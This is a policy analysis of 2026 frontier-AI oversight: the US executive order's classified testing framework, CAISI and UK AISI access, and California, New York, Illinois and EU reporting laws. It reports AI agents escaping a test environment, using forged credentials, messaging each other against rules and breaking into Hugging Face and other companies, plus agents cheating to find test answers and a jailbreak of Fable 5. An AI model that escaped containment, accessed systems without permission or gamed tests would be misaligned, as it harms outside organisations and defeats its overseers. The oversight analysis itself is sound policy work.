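Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, after hosting the first AI safety summit. The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute that November. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that its standards would no longer limit innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Less than a year later, the administration was asking companies for more access.

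| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations |
| Early May | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
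| 26 June | OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to organisations the government has vetted |
| 17 and 23 July | CAISI publishes assessments of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, of Kimi K3 |
| 4 August | The White House reviews its testing framework with companies |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants American tests before British ones |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the administration has reversed that request |

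Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. NIST said the tests would focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that Meta still hadn't signed an agreement in late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to.

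CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests, and neither has direct power over companies. CAISI's budget is $10 million, and half of a two-year loan brings it to about $15 million for the year. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. Lawmakers tried to add more, but a procedural rule stopped them.

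The British institute also has better connections than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so an alarming result can quickly reach somebody who can act on it. CAISI has strong technical staff, but nobody in the federal government has to listen to them.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

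The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a testing system in consultation with other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

The agencies begin by creating a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention training compute, so a model trained with little compute can still qualify if it is good enough at hacking. Latham & Watkins suggested 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several state laws, as a useful reference point, and thought the federal definition was unlikely to cover many more models than that. The threshold was a poor guide, because Anthropic's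 Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute.

The director of the NSA then decides whether a model meets the classified criteria, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. This puts an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on federal standards.

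A developer can ask the government whether the framework covers a model still under development. Because the threshold is secret, a company may have to reveal a model's existence to find out. This could be the order's most useful feature for early warning, since officials could learn of a model well before release, but only if the developer chooses to ask.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins note that this period ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. GPT-5.6 went to vetted organisations about two weeks before its general release on 9 July. On that schedule, a full 30-day review would have begun about six weeks before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer who offers three would still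 be within the terms.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it over concerns that it would hold back innovation, and the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is enough to run the tests, settle disagreements with the developer and fix what the testers find. CAISI's reports on Chinese models suggest that a month is about right for the tests alone, so most repairs would have to come later.

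The government and the developer also jointly choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure. In a separate part of the order, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Without such an arrangement, a hospital would not benefit from the NSA's knowledge that a model can break into its systems.

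The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. As Just Security explains, the president could not have created a licensing system without either an existing legal power, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

### The framework that companies could not copy

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but gave no details of the measures or of how the government would report the results. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but The Next Web reported that the White House would not disclose its contents. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at a meeting on 4 August.

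Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about such meetings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, so they seem to have preferred accurate results to longer notice.

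A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the missing incident rules reported that attendees had not been allowed to scan or photograph the final document and were relying on memory. They still had questions about whom to contact, who would review a model and which models counted, and one source summed up the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

That vagueness partly undoes the advantage of measuring ability directly. Even a secret threshold can be precise, and a developer can ask whether its model crosses it. But if the working definition depends on a shared understanding between officials and a few large companies, a newcomer with an unexpectedly strong model may not realise it is expected to come forward. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out anyway.

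Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, among other questions.

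The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a more specific criticism of the NSA's role. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed a type of attack, for instance, the agency that overlooked it would also declare the model below the threshold.

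The federation wants federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to serve as independent assessors, and the government to make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres would be independent of AI developers but not of the Defense Department, which would choose them and already has contracts with them. That degree of independence might be enough to catch technical errors, but probably not to resist political pressure.

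### Claude Mythos: who knew, and what they did

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of these arrangements so far, because its hacking ability was a surprise and the developer disclosed it. In April, Anthropic revealed that the model was highly proficient at finding flaws in existing software, which could help attackers as well as defenders (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The company held back a full public release and gave the model to a limited group of organisations to look for vulnerabilities.

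UK AISI's tests confirmed an exceptional jump in hacking ability. CAISI did not publish its score for the model until 17 July, about three months after the announcement, when it included the score as a comparison in its report on GLM-5.2.

Anthropic's agreement with NIST gave CAISI a way to access the model before the announcement. Because the agreement did not provide for publishing results, outsiders cannot use it to tell how early CAISI learned of the ability or which senior officials it told. The public warning came from Anthropic, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could have released the same model and said much less about it.

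Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos. Klare writes that AI experts soon realised other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar abilities or would soon have them. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, warned that China might be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped. The Brennan Center says Mythos helped to motivate the executive order, which came 33 to 62 days after the model's release, depending on which day in April the model was released.

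Sulmeyer was right. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic judged similar to Mythos Preview at hacking, was due to become downloadable on 28 August. That was four to five months after Mythos Preview appeared, and the administration had spent most of that time deciding how to test such models. A full 30-day review that began on the day of the August meeting would have ended on 3 September. The time wasn't entirely wasted, since Anthropic's chosen organisations could look for flaws from April and the clearinghouse was due by 2 July. But the delay shows how much longer it takes to set up a new testing system than for a developer to decide to hold a model back.

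In the second week of June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with extra safeguards. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said complying meant disabling both models for all customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had already tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

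The reason appears to have been a jailbreak reported by Amazon, which officials thought could let unapproved users use Fable's hacking capabilities. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Fable could do. Those results had little effect on what happened. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were among the officials who weighed in on the response. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, eventually pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

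The government took its most drastic action against an American model that year after the model's release, apparently because of a report from another company. Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. That is fair, but the new order's tests did not exist yet, and a working jailbreak is a legitimate reason for concern. A better argument for formal testing is that testers could have attacked the safeguards before the launch, when a failure would have delayed Anthropic's release without affecting its customers.

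### The order to stop publishing

Also in June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account. CAISI could keep testing and sharing its results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

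The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The security argument for it is reasonable. A detailed report on an unreleased model could show a thief which model is worth stealing or an attacker which weaknesses are still unpatched. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them for later use.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to object. Senator Budd's office (2026) released the objection on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable and that foreign theft and manipulation of models were real risks, but argued that published findings help outside researchers and companies understand frontier AI. He also noted that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security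 flaws in DeepSeek's. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

The two arguments mostly concern different models. Secrecy makes most sense for an unreleased American model, particularly while its flaws have not been fixed. It makes much less sense for an open-weight Chinese model, because anyone can download the model and run similar tests, and withholding the results mainly leaves defenders less informed.

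CAISI's next publications fit that distinction. It published its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after news of the pause. Six days later, it and UK AISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, which put the model far behind the best American models at hacking. Either officials had relaxed the instruction or they made exceptions for Chinese models. Both reports came out before the August deadline for the framework, so CAISI did not have to wait for the whole order to take effect.

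The two reports also gave hacking scores for American models, as a comparison. A bank without early access could therefore learn more about American models from the government's reports on Chinese models than from any official report on the American ones. This information comes late, because CAISI publishes it only when a foreign release prompts a report.

### American testers before British ones

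In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

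Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and it was working with the government to give more domestic and international partners access.

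The official's reason is partly convincing, because a model that finds thousands of new flaws is less dangerous to share after people have repaired the most important ones. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and they would have less time to prepare. The policy would also have a drawback for the United States. If UK AISI does find vulnerabilities that other agencies overlook, as Transformer says, excluding it until the American tests are over makes it less likely that a flaw will be found while the developer still has time to fix it.

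Seventeen days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without running into trouble with the White House. Officials in London had lost early access to at least one frontier model even though neither British law nor the institute's abilities had changed, so Britain's access depends on Washington as well as on the companies.

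### What these tests leave out

Participation is voluntary, but companies have reason to wonder what would happen if they refused. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and every company had seen Anthropic lose its two models overnight. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. That is probably true for a large company about to launch a famous model, but less true for a developer the government doesn't know about, because officials can only pressure a company when they have some idea of what it has built.

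The public also can't tell who takes part. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies in the programme, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The European Commission, by contrast, has a legal power to evaluate models without their makers' consent.

The order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but exceptionally good at designing pathogens could stay below the threshold and so never count as a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements cover more, since its tests include biology and chemistry. But those agreements are voluntary too, and in June CAISI's results had little influence even on a decision about hacking.

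The framework also depends on a planned release. A company that keeps a model for its own staff has no release date from which to count back 30 days. It can still ask whether a model under development is covered, but the August advice is to submit versions close to release. A review shortly before launch can come too late to prevent harm during the developer's own testing, such as the accidents of July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests.

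Since October, a White House task force has been trying to fill some of these gaps. It told developers to report security incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December, its leaders and company executives reached a nonbinding accord that set deadlines for four goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Some companies had already let independent evaluators work inside their offices.

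None of this gives Washington an early look at foreign models. Ropes & Gray note that submitting a model to an American intelligence agency for classified tests could raise security concerns in a foreign developer's own country. That might make a French company hesitate, and a Chinese company would have even less reason to agree. Open models are also excluded, even though nobody can reverse their release. The NSA's classified benchmark could have shown officials how dangerous GLM-5.3 was, but only after Z.ai had given them a way to use it.

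## What do transparency and incident-reporting laws bring to light?

American pre-release tests depend on a company's consent. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, however, have passed laws that require developers to report on their models, with fines for those that don't. Officials there learn only what the law requires companies to report, and only about the models it covers.

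California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an overhauled version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that also requires yearly independent audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed its Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act.

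### Four laws side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP, or any the Commission designates |
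| Revenue test for the fullest duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public | To the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
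| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | No separate summary |
| Public account of incidents | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 | Yearly and anonymised, from 2028 | Yearly and anonymised, from 2029 | None required |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

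AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions word for word. All three count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Levi and colleagues say New York uses a 100-person threshold and a test of compute cost, but neither is in the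 amended text.

New York and Illinois will also require a large developer to register before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The filing identifies the company, its owners and a contact person, but not its models. New York's office can write further reporting rules, a power SB 53 doesn't give California's office.

The fines differ far more than the definitions. For a company that barely counts as large, California's maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU could fine a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue €600 million, or 3 percent. California's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to report them.

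### What California learns, and when

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Smaller developers give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They choose their own tests, but must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

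Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but access given mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company can therefore publish its report on launch day, which gives the public no advance warning. A model used only inside the company needs no such report.

Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. This is the only routine report under SB 53 from which the government can learn about a model before its release, so it could be the most useful part of the law for early warning. But the developer may choose another "reasonable schedule", and the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The public can't obtain the summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them.

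Other parts of government may not see the summaries of internal risk either. A clause in California's law lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries. New York's version covers both reports and summaries.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

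- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

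If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can report a danger before any harm occurs and without waiting for the company's next summary. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

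Employees who are covered have fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter.

California's new whistleblower chapter covers only a small group of employees, though. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The chapter does not cover an engineer without a safety role who notices something odd in a server log. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but not for reporting only that a model has a dangerous ability.

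Unlike the rest of the law, the whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), whatever its training compute. The employee's company must have trained, or begun training, at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the warning can be about a smaller model. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, and the EU's AI Act extends the general European whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. New York's amended act has no whistleblower provision.

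### What lawmakers took out

SB 53 was already much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. The table draws on *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that lists changes made to address opponents' concerns.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
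| Revenue that makes a developer large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Only the legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
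| Certain types of incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if harm resulted |

One change, however, widened the definition of a catastrophe. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to the committee's analysis, while the final law sets it at 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Limiting reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm weakened early warning the most. Airlines report near misses because the next one may be a crash, and the AI equivalent is a model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone. Opponents of broader reporting reasonably worried that an office receiving every case would be overwhelmed, because test models misbehave constantly. But lawmakers could have excluded trivial cases by requiring a serious breach of containment rather than an injury.

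### Why reports of harm come late

SB 53's release reports and internal summaries mostly cover risk and capability, meaning what a model can do, usually as measured by a test. Its incident reports mostly cover harm a model has already caused.

The government learns of a model's ability from a harm report only after the ability has caused harm, someone has noticed the harm, and the developer has reported it. A reporting deadline limits only the time between discovery and report. New York and Illinois cut that limit from 15 days to 3, which saves at most 12 days, however long the earlier steps take.

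Harm reports come too late to warn the first victim, but they can still warn others. A company with similar models can check its own records, and defenders can prepare for the next attacker. The reports' value depends on how quickly the information spreads, but all three state laws keep the reports confidential.

### The agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, also took part. OpenAI gives the dates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

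| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| April to July | | Models enter three organisations' systems during security tests |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes testing | |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents enter outside systems | |
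| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in | |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| Week of 23 July | | Anthropic begins reviewing old test records |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report | |

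Hugging Face told the public about the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI took ten days from the first entry into an outside system to notice that something was wrong, then published two days later. Its first announcement therefore came before every deadline in the table of laws that could have applied to it. A 15-day limit counted from 19 July would have expired on 3 August.

Anthropic took much longer to notice. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July, so the earliest went undetected for at least about twelve weeks. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models mistook real organisations for part of the exercise, and in one case the invented target had the same name as a real company,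 according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection before the review.

That review began the same week as OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the disclosure prompted the other company to look. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that the party that caused a harm may hold the only records of it, and may not read them until something outside prompts it to. A reporting duty that begins at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder.

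On 4 August, UK AISI reported another case from its own tests, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The government knew about this case first because it was running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Which duties applied?

Pho reported that, according to California, the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's text mostly supports this. Nobody died or was injured, nothing suggests a billion dollars of damage, and nobody stole a frontier model's weights and used them to hurt someone.

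The deception category is more open to argument. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, sometimes with forged credentials, in a test meant to provoke hacking exercises, not an escape from OpenAI's own network. A prosecutor could argue that this deception fell outside the test's purpose. OpenAI could answer that the agents were cheating to find test answers, which doesn't show a materially increased risk of killing 50 people. California evidently took a view closer to the second. Anthropic's incidents are an easier case, because its models mistook real systems for the exercise and had no need to deceive Anthropic.

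Even if the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, their shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have applied, because they use the same four categories and these events fall outside them. The EU's Code has a category that fits these cases better, serious cybersecurity breaches, with a deadline of five days. The dispute over the EU's research exemption includes whether this category covers a model in testing.

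A duty to report near misses could have given early warning. The internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and OpenAI's timeline dates the first such access to 26 May. If the law had required a report within 15 days of that date, the report would have been due on 10 June, 29 days before the agents entered an outside system.

Reporting depends on news of an incident reaching whoever files the reports. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or grasp its importance. A quarterly summary at the end of June might have left it out for the same reason. A whistleblower might have reported it, but a member of that team would have needed a safety role and reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger, which would have been hard to infer from agents leaving each other notes.

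OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would clearly cover the July break-ins, but it might not cover the signs in late May, when the agents were still mostly misusing OpenAI's own systems. A rule that applied as soon as a model escaped the developer's controls would give earlier notice but also produce more reports.

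OpenAI's public disclosure gave everyone else some warning, 38 days before the weights of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking so far, were due to be released. But OpenAI chose to publish. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have complied by reporting confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

### Would DeepSeek have triggered any of these laws?

California, New York and Illinois had not yet passed their laws when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. The EU's AI Act was already in force, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Even if the state laws had applied at the time, DeepSeek would have had no duties under them, whatever its revenue, because R1 was below their threshold of 10^26 FLOP. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate worked out earlier. The state laws also count the later training that turned V3 into R1, but even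 if that added 10 percent, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24, and R1 would have needed about 28 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

New York's original RAISE Act came closer to covering DeepSeek. According to JD Supra, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek put V3's cost at $5.576 million, just above that threshold. But the model used for distillation had to be a frontier model itself, and GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was far below the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek's R1 series, which helped to train V3, was smaller still. The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Even on the worst assumptions about the source of V3's training data, the act's duties would probably not have applied to DeepSeek. The 2026 amendment removed the distillation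 rule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it also replaced the compute-cost test for large developers with California's revenue test.

V3 and R1 also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, the Commission can still designate a model whose capabilities match those of the largest ones, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. It could have designated R1 this way, but only after somebody had tested the model. That would have taken until weeks or months after release, too late to give warning before 27 January.

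The EU's notification rule would have given much more notice if V3's training compute had crossed the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it, and according to the Act's preamble, developers plan their compute in advance. DeepSeek trained V3 for about 57 days. If it had known the total compute on the first day, the Commission would have been notified at least 43 days before training ended, which was at least 75 days before the market fell. None of the state laws has an equivalent rule. A notice about compute would still not have revealed how capable V3 was.

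A release report under California's SB 53 would have added little to what DeepSeek disclosed about V3. DeepSeek published a technical report on the day it released the model, with more detail on training and test scores than the law requires. The report did not include an assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Frontier models that are not "frontier models"

This is a domestic problem too. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so they are not frontier models under SB 53, even where they advanced the frontier in the ordinary sense. The act does not require Anthropic to publish release reports for them, include them in its quarterly summaries or report incidents involving them. Anthropic can do all this voluntarily, and the act encourages developers to report such incidents.

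The gap applies however serious the incident is. The first of Anthropic's security incidents involved Opus 4.7. Anthropic has not said how much compute that model used, but Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4.x models is about 7 × 10^25. If that is right, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report an incident in which Opus 4.7 killed someone.

Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and its largest models may well exceed it. If so, SB 53 protects a safety employee who warns about one of its smaller models. California would then rely on whistleblowers for information about models that the company need not report on.

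By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to favour a test that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A developer can apply a compute threshold before training, but outsiders struggle to verify it, as the mistaken estimates of Claude's compute showed. Outsiders can check a capability threshold by testing a released model, but a developer can't apply it before training because there is no model to test yet. Using both thresholds would be the natural answer.

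The department can only recommend the change, and the legislature would have to pass it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California can manage this because it passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress might take years to update a federal copy of the law.

### The first year

The first official figures will come from California's two yearly reports, one on incidents and one on whistleblowers, which begin on 1 January 2027 and will give only anonymised totals. Until then, the public record consists mainly of what companies have published and other people's analysis of it.

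The most specific complaint came in September from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in a risk tier for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

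OpenAI replied that it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the framework's highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident had just illustrated. The complaint looks strong on the published facts, because SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding. Three violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Still, the episode shows the value of making companies publish their frameworks, since a small nonprofit could find the gap by comparing two public documents.

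California's officials have responded to the July incident mostly outside SB 53's reporting system. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI's products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). An investigator with a subpoena can demand records that no routine report would contain, but first needs to know that there is something to investigate. In this case, OpenAI and Hugging Face had already announced the incident.

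In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and the narrower law, said the law had been a mistake.

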